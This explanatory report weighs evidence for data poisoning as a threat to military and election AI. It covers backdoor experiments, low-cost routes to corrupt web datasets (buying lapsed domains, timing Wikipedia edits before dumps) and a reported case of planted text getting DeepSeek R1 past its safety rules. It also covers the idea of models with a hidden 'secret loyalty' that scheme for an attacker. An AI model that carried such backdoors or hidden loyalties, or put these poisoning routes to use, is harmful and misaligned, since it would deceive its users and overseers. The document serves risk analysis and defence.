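# Data poisoning of military and election-related AI: the national-security argument and its evidence

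## What data poisoning is and how it differs from other attacks

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns, so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. In the first known attack, in 2006, researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Others have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models, mostly in the laboratory. Data poisoning has recently become a concern in national security as well as computer security, because governments and armed forces increasingly rely on models trained on data they did not collect. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability.

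Whether that judgement is right depends partly on what counts as poisoning. A trusted system may give a wrong answer because someone corrupted its training data, doctored the object in front of its camera, or planted a false page where it looks things up. These attacks need different kinds of access, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. The terms for distinguishing them come largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current taxonomy Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

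### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. The developer supplies hundreds or thousands of photographs of stop signs. For each one, the training program compares the model's output with the correct label, computes a penalty for the difference (the loss) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the weights encode patterns of colour and shape that go with the label "stop sign". Nobody writes a rule for stop signs, and it is hard to work one out from the weights afterwards. If some of the examples are false, the training program has no other source to check them against.

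In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model practises predicting the next word or word fragment (a token) in an enormous body of text, so the correct answers are already in the text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, which is why developers gather text from all over the internet. No team could read all of it. Fine-tuning then uses far smaller datasets, such as example answers written by people or human judgements about which of two answers is better. A fine-tuning set is easier to inspect, but Hershkovitz points out that its narrowness also makes it easier to influence. Many organisations skip pretraining and fine-tune someone else's model, which may retain whatever the earlier data put into its weights.

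Some systems also look up material while answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a document store or the web for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights don't change, but its answer depends on the retrieved text as well as on what it learned in training.

### A formal definition

Let *D* be the honest training set, made up of inputs *x* with correct outputs *y*. Let *F* be the model, θ its weights and *L* the loss. The attacker contributes a set *P* of examples, either new ones or altered versions of old ones. The developer, unaware of this, trains on the mixture in the usual way:

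$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D' \cup P} L\big(F_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

Here *D′* is whatever remains of *D* in its original form; if the attacker only adds examples, it is the whole of *D*. A score *S* measures how far the resulting model does what the attacker wants, and the attacker looks for the set that makes the score as high as possible within a limit of *m* examples:

$$\max_{|P|\,\le\, m} \; S(\theta_P)$$

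Researchers call data poisoning a bilevel problem because one optimisation (training the model) sits inside another (choosing the poisoned data). In practice, many attackers use cruder methods, such as mislabelling examples. Either way, the attacker can change the model's weights only through a training run that somebody else controls. How well the attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the rest of the data, the model's design and the developer's filters. A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to access.

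The score *S* can reward different things. In an availability attack, it rewards general failure. An early attack on spam filters used spam containing many words typical of legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail too. Such widespread damage usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy. A targeted attack is much harder to notice because it affects only a few chosen cases. The target can also be a whole group. Hershkovitz imagines a system for spotting online radicalisation that works normally for most people but rates posts from one minority as high-risk.

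A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, pattern or object. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first published backdoor poisoning attack, describes two conditions the attacker wants to meet. The model must reach the accuracy the customer demands on a test set the attacker never sees, and it must give the attacker's answer instead of an honest model's on any input that carries the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a camera system, for example, must also get the trigger in front of the camera. The second requirement may be easier to meet with a language model, since the attacker can choose a trigger phrase that innocent users will type anyway.

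Attacks also differ in whether the labels are false. Label flipping gives an unaltered example the wrong label, such as "lorry" for a photograph of a tank. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, but the attacker alters the content so that the model associates the right label with a misleading feature. Clean-label attacks are suited to cases where someone else does the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but they require the attacker to have less access. The distinction largely doesn't apply to the pretraining of language models, because the text has no separate labels.

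Researchers describe most experiments with two numbers, the poisoning rate and the attack success rate. In a hypothetical case, a developer collects 9,950 correctly labelled photographs to train a vehicle classifier. An attacker adds 50 photographs of army trucks with a small white cross on the door, all labelled "ambulance". The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data, here 50 of 10,000 photographs, or 0.5%. The attack success rate is the share of new photographs of army trucks with the cross that the trained model labels as ambulances. If it does so for 180 of 200, the rate is 90%.

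Those figures mean little without the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, which indicates whether the developer would have noticed anything, and the rate at which a clean model makes the same mistake. If a model trained without the 50 photographs also labels 10 of the 200 crossed trucks as ambulances, poisoning accounts for 85 percentage points of the 90. Published poisoning rates also need careful reading, because researchers do not all use the same denominator. Gu and colleagues describe taking a fraction *p* of the original set and adding that many poisoned copies, so a *p* of 100% would leave half of the combined set unpoisoned.

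### Attacks that resemble poisoning

The nearest relatives of data poisoning differ from it in what the attacker changes, and when.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Before or during training | Changed, by the developer's own training run |
| Evasion attack | The input | In use | None |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents the system looks up | In use | None |
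| Prompt injection | Instructions in the text the model receives | In use | None |
| Weight tampering | The weights themselves | Usually after training | Changed directly |
| Propaganda | What people read, hear or watch | At any time | None |

An evasion attack leaves θ fixed and searches for a change to *x* that produces the wrong output. Some evasion attacks use elaborate mathematics, but others are simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The service already had this weakness, as most models of this kind do to some degree, and nobody had corrupted its training data to create it.

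Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. An attacker who controls a web page or an email can put a command in it, and a model that reads it may carry out the command. Retrieval poisoning plants false material where a system will look it up. It uses the same route but needs no command, since a false statement in a plausible document may be enough. Vassilev and colleagues classify this "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection because in both cases the attacker controls something the system reads while it runs. The grouping makes sense as a description of the attacker's access, but it is less helpful to a defender, because a filter that removes hidden commands will still let through a document that only contains a false statement.

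Hershkovitz defines data poisoning differently, and inconsistently. The memorandum's summary includes the manipulation of training sets, ready-made models and "upstream knowledge repositories", while its chapter of definitions limits the term to the training phase. The narrower definition is better for weighing evidence, because a false page in a knowledge repository stops affecting answers once someone deletes it, whereas a falsehood absorbed in training stays in the weights until the developer retrains or repairs the model. An experiment in which a chatbot retrieves and repeats a planted article therefore shows little about whether anyone could have trained the same falsehood into it. The same web page can affect a model both ways if a search tool finds it and a crawler later collects it for training.

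Weight tampering alters a model's weights directly rather than through its training data. In 2026 Eclypsium, a security firm in Portland, demonstrated such an attack in the memory of the machine running the model, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. The researchers greatly raised the probability that one model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

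The attack generally works only if the intruder is on a network that reaches one of the small auxiliary computers operators use to run and manage servers, and certain security settings must also be off. Eclypsium demonstrated the attack on a platform from Nvidia, which replied that the industry knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection can block them. Two outside hardware specialists who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one called the attack fundamentally the same as older attacks on computer memory.

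The output could look exactly like that of a poisoned model, but the two attacks need largely different remedies. No audit of the training data would have revealed Eclypsium's change, and loading a fresh copy of the model would presumably have removed it. A fresh copy of a poisoned model would still be poisoned. NIST calls attacks that alter a model's parameters "model poisoning". The term covers suppliers who deliver a doctored model. It also covers participants who submit malicious updates in federated learning, where many parties train a model jointly by sending in updates. Eclypsium's attack also changed the weights directly, but it took place after training had finished, and NIST places poisoning in the training stage.

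Propaganda works only if people see it and believe it. Hershkovitz considers this the main difference from data poisoning, whose victims may never see the planted material, only its effect on the output of a tool they trust. Poisoning reaches people by a different route, but an analyst or voter still has to accept the tool's output.

### Two stickers on a stop sign

In two experiments from 2017, a sticker on a stop sign caused a neural network to classify it as a speed limit sign, but only one experiment involved poisoning.

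Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a model that nobody had tampered with. They computed black and white patches, shaped to resemble graffiti, to make the model label a sign "Speed Limit 45" from many distances and angles. With the patches on a real sign, the model gave that wrong label in 100% of the images taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had built the model themselves and had full knowledge of it. The model also only classified pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene.

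Gu and colleagues stamped images of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, or in other runs with a picture of a bomb or a flower. They labelled these images as speed limit signs and added them to a training set drawn from 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. The resulting networks misclassified between 90% and 94% of stamped stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained without the stamped images. But the network trained on the bomb stamp recognised only 76% of clean speed limit signs, compared with 88% for the unpoisoned network. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a poisoned network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

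The two attacks differ in why the sticker works. Eykholt's patches had to exploit weaknesses the model already had, while Gu's team could pick almost any mark because training would teach the model to respond to it. Gu's team showed this by comparing poisoned and unpoisoned networks in a variant of the attack where the trigger was meant to produce any wrong label. The yellow square lowered the unpoisoned network's average accuracy from 90% to 82%, and cut the poisoned network's to 1.3%.

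*BadNets* is an imperfect test of poisoning by an outsider. In its threat model, a customer hands the whole training job to a dishonest contractor, who can change the training settings or even write the weights by hand. In some earlier trials on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the settings before training would converge. Under the definition above, the developer trains as usual and the attacker can't make such adjustments. The experiment is good evidence that corrupted examples can teach a network a hidden rule, but weaker evidence that an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's data could do the same.

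The backdoor also partly survived a change of task. When the team retrained a poisoned US-sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on stamped ones. An unpoisoned network's accuracy was 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

Policy writing uses both kinds of sticker as examples. Comiter correctly presents tape on a stop sign as an "input attack", his term for evasion, and cites the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues. But he goes further than they did in writing that the tape turns the sign into a green light for a self-driving car. Their model classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the experiment did not use a self-driving car. Hershkovitz's hypothetical battlefield system, which classifies any drone with a certain sticker as friendly, involves an attack like the one in *BadNets*, because someone must have corrupted the training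 beforehand.

In later tests on commercial cars, the attackers changed only the signs, so the results concern evasion and are not evidence for or against poisoning. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. A broader study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), found that known attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems but did far worse overall than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial sign readers commonly have a form of spatial memory, which earlier tests had not accounted for.

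## The national-security argument and its five premises

Security researchers were warning governments about poisoned training data before ChatGPT existed. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that developers build AI applications from datasets, ready-made models and code libraries to which thousands of strangers have contributed. Lohn thought it practically inevitable that someone would corrupt these shared resources. Lohn also acknowledged that the risks were probably significant but that it was hard to know how serious they were.

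Official warnings have been more measured. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance written with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers malicious data as one of three main risks, alongside weaknesses in the data supply chain and data drift, the gradual change in real-world inputs that makes a model out of date. Citing research from 2023, the agencies call two methods of poisoning web datasets "viable threats" to anyone who trains on such data. The NSA's press release (2025) called the guidance "critically relevant" to the Defense Department and its contractors. CISA's notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), urges vigilance but doesn't use the word "poisoning".

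Two reports from 2026 make stronger claims. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that backdoors in advanced models are already technically feasible and that states are the most likely attackers. In a memorandum from a research project supported by Israel's National Cyber Directorate and defence ministry, Hershkovitz writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". But the memorandum's chapter on training says that attacks on the training stages of language models "remain largely theoretical" for models in use. Trade journalism tends to leave out such qualifications. In an article promoting a defence conference in February 2027, ExecutiveGov says that adversaries are actively seeking ways to compromise defence AI and may be targeting its data. The article cites laboratory studies, prompt-injection experiments and a Russian propaganda network as evidence, but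 no attack on a military system.

### Attackers, goals and access

These authors have different attackers in mind and assume different kinds of access.

| Source | Attacker | Goal | Access assumed | System attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn | Spies, hackers and disgruntled insiders, including Chinese and Russian government hackers | To seize control of an application or make it fail at a critical time | Contributing to or replacing public datasets, models and code | Any application built on shared resources |
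| NSA | Anyone, including people with little money | Inaccurate results, poor decisions, weakened security | Buying lapsed web domains or editing public pages | Models trained on web data, and systems built on those models |
| Banerjee and Aarne | States, insiders, terrorist groups, misaligned AI agents | To degrade a model or make it serve the attacker | Public web pages for pretraining; usually a position inside the company for later training | The most advanced general-purpose models, especially in US government use |
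| Hershkovitz | Eight groups, from states to hobbyists | To distort decisions and erode trust in institutions | Public data, model repositories, labelling work, document stores | Military, intelligence, infrastructure, financial and public-service systems |

Lohn argues largely by analogy with attacks on ordinary software. Intruders whom investigators linked to China altered the code in Juniper Networks' firewalls, and customers around the world installed it. Russia's NotPetya malware also spread through the software supply chain. In 2016 an undergraduate infected 23 US government accounts and two military ones by giving a code package a name similar to that of a popular package. These cases are good evidence that states attack suppliers and that misplaced trust lets attackers in, but they are weaker evidence about training data. Malicious code does what its author wrote on every machine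 that runs it, whereas a model trained on a false example also learns from all the accurate ones, and the attacker can't see the result until somebody else has trained the model.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about pretraining. An outsider can put text on the public web without breaking into anything, but can't control whether it survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. They call this a "spray and pray" operation. Someone with access to the fine-tuning data can study the filters and write examples to get past them, but most of that data is private, so the attacker usually has to be an insider or recruit one. User feedback is an exception. If a company trains on users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, outsiders could prompt it to give bad answers and then rate them highly.

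Banerjee and Aarne also separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. They thought states were unlikely to bother with sabotage while AI was not yet central to developing weapons. Subversion can be a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking about the same sensitive topics repeatedly. Backdoors are harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne's examples include a coding model that adds subtle flaws when it recognises a US government project and a drone that fails to engage any target bearing a certain mark. They worry most about a "secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for its attacker without needing a trigger. They judged that models could not yet do this but might be able to before long.

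Hershkovitz's case rests largely on the claim that poisoning is easier to deliver than other attacks. A conventional cyberattacker generally has to break into a protected system, whereas a poisoner can publish corrupted material and wait for institutions to collect it. Because many agencies build on the same public datasets and models, one corrupted source could affect all of them. The memorandum warns of systems that overlook enemy forces or identify friendly ones as hostile, and of poisoned satellite-image classifiers whose mistakes nobody on the ground can check. A backdoor might also stay dormant until a wartime trigger appears, such as a pattern on enemy vehicles or a kind of radio interference that never occurs in peacetime.

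The memorandum presents these military scenarios more confidently than its evidence supports. It illustrates dormant poisoning with a Post-it note on a stop sign, but in the experiment it cites, Eykholt and colleagues attacked a model that had not been poisoned. It also reports that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other go-betweens for states, but it names none of the incidents, and the footnote lists mainly technical papers and surveys.

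The sources disagree on two points that affect the argument. Hershkovitz includes criminals among the attackers and writes that some already sell poisoning as a service, while Banerjee and Aarne leave them out because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. Hershkovitz also expects poisoned logistics and maintenance systems to deteriorate slowly, so that the damage looks like ordinary drift, whereas the NSA and its partners advise operators that gradual change more likely indicates drift and abrupt change an attack. If Hershkovitz is right, operators who follow that advice would mistake the slowest attacks for drift.

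### The five premises

The strong form of the argument concludes that data poisoning is a major risk to defence, intelligence or election systems. None of these authors sets out every step, but the conclusion depends on five claims about an attacker and a system:

1. Reach: the attacker can place corrupted data where the system's developer will train on it.
2. Potency: the amount the attacker can place is enough to make the trained system behave as the attacker wants.
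3. Concealment: nobody removes the poison, or notices its effects and corrects them, in time to prevent the harm.
4. Consequence: the changed behaviour alters a decision or action that matters to defence, intelligence or an election.
5. Intent: the attacker chooses to poison the system, although other methods may be available.

For retrieval poisoning, reach means getting a document into the collection the system searches, and potency means getting the model to rely on that document.

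The conclusion fails if any of these claims is false. Without reach, the corrupted data never gets into training, and without potency, it doesn't have the effect the attacker wants. If the developer catches the poison in time, the attack costs money and delays the work but does not mislead anyone. A poisoned model has no serious consequence if nobody uses it for important work, and a vulnerability does no damage if nobody chooses to exploit it.

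All five must also be true of the same system. If *s* stands for a system, the argument needs

$$\exists s\,\big[\text{Reach}(s)\land\text{Potency}(s)\land\text{Concealment}(s)\land\text{Consequence}(s)\land\text{Intent}(s)\big]$$

Evidence gathered from different systems supports only a weaker statement:

$$\exists s\,\text{Reach}(s)\;\land\;\exists s\,\text{Potency}(s)\;\land\;\cdots\;\land\;\exists s\,\text{Intent}(s)$$

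Suppose anyone can add text to the web pages a chatbot learns from, and an air force relies on a separate classifier to identify aircraft from its own radar data. An attacker could easily reach the chatbot's training data, and the classifier's errors could have serious consequences, but those two facts don't mean that either system is at risk of a consequential attack.

Hershkovitz's best answer to this objection is that the two kinds of system are often connected. According to the memorandum, defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, so poison on the open web could end up in classified work. This connection would give an attacker reach, but potency would need separate evidence, because the poison would have to survive the agency's own training and affect the new task. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, a backdoor only partly survived retraining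 on another country's signs.

The premises also affect one another. Adding more poisoned data tends to strengthen an attack, but it gives a filter or an inspector more to find. A backdoor with a very rare trigger is hard to discover by testing, but the trigger must still appear when the attacker needs it. The argument therefore needs evidence that a single attack can be both powerful and hidden.

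One of Hershkovitz's arguments does not depend on all five premises. Commanders who merely suspect poisoning may delay decisions, overrule a sound system or stop using it. An enemy could cause this harm by spreading a rumour, without changing any data. The danger is plausible, but it comes from mistrust, and exaggerated warnings about poisoning could make it worse.

### One attempt and fifty

Because the argument needs every premise, the chances multiply. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each of the five conditions has a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. Since intent is one of the conditions, an "attempt" here means an opportunity that the attacker may decide not to take. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

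$$0.5^5=\frac{1}{32}\approx 3\%$$

With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{50}\approx 80\%$$

A sceptic can reasonably say that an attack on one system will probably fail, while an official responsible for a whole government can accept the same odds and reasonably expect at least one success across 50 such systems. Hershkovitz takes the official's view and advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur.

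The result is also very sensitive to the starting figure:

| Chance of each condition | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3% | 80% |
| 80% | 33% | Over 99.9% |

Two people who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree greatly about the conclusion. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about each premise, not just a series of plausible-sounding steps.

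The 80% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, and real ones often would not be. Fifty agencies might use models from the same developer and so depend on the same filter to catch the poison. In the extreme case, all 50 attempts succeed or fail together, so the chance of any success falls back to 3%, but a success compromises all 50 systems. The average number of successes is about 1.6 either way. Hershkovitz and Lohn both stress shared suppliers, which in this example would make a successful attack rarer but much more widespread.

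A successful attack might also do little damage, such as distorting a minor forecast and wasting a few hours of work. Whether the overall risk is "major" depends on both how many attacks succeed and how much damage they do.

### Grades of evidence

Writers on poisoning often put experiments, attempted attacks and actual damage under one heading. Five grades keep them apart:

- Shown in a laboratory: researchers demonstrated an attack, or its feasibility, under conditions they controlled.
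- Planted in real data: someone put corrupted or misleading material into a source that developers actually use.
- Absorbed by a model: a developer trained a model on that material, and there is evidence that the model learned from it.
- Behaviour changed: a system in real use produced different output because of the material.
- Decision changed: a person or machine acted differently because of that output.

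A higher grade is closer to real harm, but it isn't necessarily better evidence on every point. Experiments give the clearest measurements of potency because a laboratory can compare a poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean one, which is usually impossible for a commercial chatbot. They show little about reach when the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Finding planted material in a source shows that it got that far, but not that any model learned from it. Retrieval can also skip a grade, since a planted page may change a chatbot's answer without the model having learned from it. None of the grades establishes intent, which requires evidence about who acted and why.

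Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases. They look quite different once graded.

| Case | What happened | Highest grade supported by the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users fed abusive messages to a Microsoft chatbot, which began to post abuse | Behaviour changed |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers showed how an attacker could corrupt widely used datasets | Shown in a laboratory |
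| Pravda network | A Russian-linked network's articles became sources on Wikipedia | Planted in real data |
| Warfarin dosing, 2018 | Researchers poisoned their own models for predicting drug doses | Shown in a laboratory |

None of the four examples involves a military system or a decision changed by poisoned output. Microsoft shut Tay down because it saw that the output was bad, not because the output misled it. The memorandum's summary refers to "manipulations" of Wikipedia and LAION, a large index of captioned web images, as though someone had carried them out to affect real models, but IEEE Spectrum described them as possible attacks that researchers had demonstrated. On Pravda, Hershkovitz counts links in Wikipedia and then asserts that the network "successfully poisons AI training data", which is a stronger claim than the links alone can support.

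### The warfarin experiment

The memorandum's most alarming numbers come from the warfarin case. Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range; a wrong dose can lead to fatal bleeding or a clot. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) took 1,400 patient records from a public dataset and trained models on a third of them to predict the weekly dose. The models were linear regressions, which multiply each fact about the patient, such as a genetic variant or another medicine, by a learned weight and add up the results.

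The team then added invented patients to the training data. A program repeatedly adjusted their records, including the doses, to make the trained model's errors as large as possible. When these records made up 20% of the training set, the predicted dose in one type of model changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poison, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. Poison designed with a substitute set of patient records worked about as well on the dosing models as poison designed with the real set, so the attack did not require exact knowledge of the training data.

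Hershkovitz reports that 75% of patients' doses changed by an average of 93.49%, repeating a sentence in the paper's introduction. The paper's detailed results show that 93.49% is the 25th percentile, not the average, so three-quarters of patients had changes at least that large. The memorandum therefore understates the effect, but its summary also wrongly attributes the result to "small, targeted changes". The result required one invented patient for every four real ones, and the attack was designed to increase errors generally, not to harm chosen patients.

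This is strong evidence of potency against a simple model with a small training set, but not of reach, since the researchers controlled the data and no clinic used the poisoned models to treat anyone. The memorandum also leaves out the defence that the same team tested. Their method, TRIM, fits a model, sets aside the records that fit it worst, and repeats until most of the poison is gone. In every test on the two main types of model, it kept the average squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, whereas older methods for handling outliers sometimes increased the error. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested a different attack on warfarin dosing, with only 2% poison. A related defence, iTrim, significantly reduced the number of patients for whom poisoning led to an unacceptable predicted dose.

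## How an adversary could reach the data

Most laboratory studies of poisoning start with the corrupted examples already in the training set, but a real attacker has to get them there. The six main routes suit very different attackers. For example, anyone can publish a web page, but corrupting a classified image archive normally takes somebody with a security clearance.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Systems that depend on it | What blocks it |
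|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Pages that a developer will collect | Commercial language models used by defence staff | Developers' filters |
| Public image datasets | Web addresses on a dataset's list | Vision models first trained on public images | Checks that each file matches the original |
| Downloaded models | A published model, or the account that publishes it | Systems adapted from somebody else's model | Signatures, isolated testing, choice of supplier |
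| Labelling contractors | Some of the people who label the data | Image classifiers and fine-tuned language models | Duplicate labelling, spot checks, vetting |
| Insiders | An employee's access or stolen credentials | Any system, including classified ones | Limits on access, logs, vetting |
| Objects in view of sensors | What a sensor records while the developer gathers examples | Classifiers trained on a military's own surveillance | The attacker's ignorance of which recordings the developer will use |

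### Lapsed domains in image datasets

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) wrote the founding study of how an adversary could reach training data, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They asked whether an outsider with little money could place chosen material in datasets that developers use, without guessing which parts of the web a developer would collect.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten image datasets. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, publishers of such datasets often distribute a list of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name, instead of the pictures. Users then download the pictures from those addresses. The picture at an address may change between the day the publisher compiles the list and the day a user downloads it. The paper calls exploiting this gap "split-view poisoning".

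The simplest way to tamper with a dataset published as a list of image addresses and captions is to buy a web domain whose owner has let it lapse. The buyer then controls which picture appears at each of the domain's addresses, while the captions on the list stay the same. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets studied. That is roughly 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces.

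Older lists were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each and recorded incoming requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned an error for every image request, so the downloaders received no false images. The logs do not show whether the downloaders were students or defence contractors.

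The team also tested what an attacker could do with this access. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) from domains that were for sale, then trained a model on the altered copy. Since an attacker could not rewrite the captions, the team chose image addresses whose captions already suited the attack. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the poisoned data made an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90% of attempts. The team did not release the poisoned models or corrupt any public dataset or model in use.

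They also searched for signs that somebody had already done this. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found only one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, which were advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains whose pictures had changed. About 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one picture that had changed since its release. Harmless changes are so common that a small attack could easily go unnoticed.

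### Timed edits to Wikipedia

The team's second attack does not require buying anything. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live pages and instead publishes complete copies of the encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made shortly before the copying program reaches an article stays in that copy permanently. The program copies articles in a predictable order, and the researchers could use public records to estimate when it would reach each one, usually to within about half an hour.

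Carlini and colleagues combined those estimates with the time editors take to undo bad edits, and calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and estimates for individual languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, which could matter to an intelligence service working in a language with little other text online.

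These percentages estimate how much of the encyclopedia an attacker could poison, but the researchers made no edits to test them. They expected edit limits and account bans to prevent poisoning on that scale in practice. But an attacker interested in one general or one disputed border would need to change only a few articles, and could try again each time a new copy was due.

### What dataset maintainers have changed

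The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets what they had found. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The researchers also added an optional check to the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. When a user turns it on, the tool discards every image that differs from the one the dataset's publisher saw.

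This check blocks split-view poisoning completely, but it also rejects many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the rest, so the check would throw away more than half of the surviving pictures to exclude a handful of malicious ones. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. A hash also can't help if the picture was already malicious when the publisher compiled the list.

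Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness in the encyclopedia's copies before the paper came out. The team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. General web archives can't use these corrections because they have no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to correct it.

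### From the open web to the Pentagon

An attacker may only have to publish text online to get it into a language model's training data. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Staheli (2026) described a hypothetical attacker who posts on blogs, forums and social media sites that a developer is likely to collect. Networks such as Pravda already publish propaganda on a large scale, but they can't ensure it gets past a developer's filters.

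Banerjee and Aarne report one case in which planted text apparently reached a model's training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories from which DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took training data for its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. If the account is right, one person with no special access influenced a leading model. But the account relies on an article that Pliny co-wrote, and users can't always tell whether a model learned planted text in training or found it through a web search.

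Defence staff now use similar commercial models. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal portal for language models, with a government version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel have used the portal. The department intends ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and suggests Grok for tasks such as market research and supply-chain management.

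ExecutiveGov points out that commercial language models learn partly from public information, which gives outsiders a possible way to influence defence work. The Pentagon has accredited the portal's two newer assistants to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. This kind of accreditation is about protecting what users type and upload, and it can't remove anything a model learned from the web before the department bought access.

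This route may soon reach more sensitive systems. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-2026 that the department was looking at taking GenAI.mil to higher levels of classification, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Stanley's buying policy is "commercial-first". Edwards also reports that the portal already hosts products from seven technology companies at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the grades for classified work, which seems to conflict with Stanley's description of higher levels as a plan. Either way, the department wants to use commercial models for classified work as well as office work.

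None of this shows that the same models choose targets or identify aircraft. Much more is publicly known about office assistants than about weapons and sensors, whose makers rarely disclose their training data. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, observe that most organisations can't afford to collect and label enough data of their own and so rely on public or commercial datasets. They are describing organisations in general and don't name any military system.

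### Models that other people have trained

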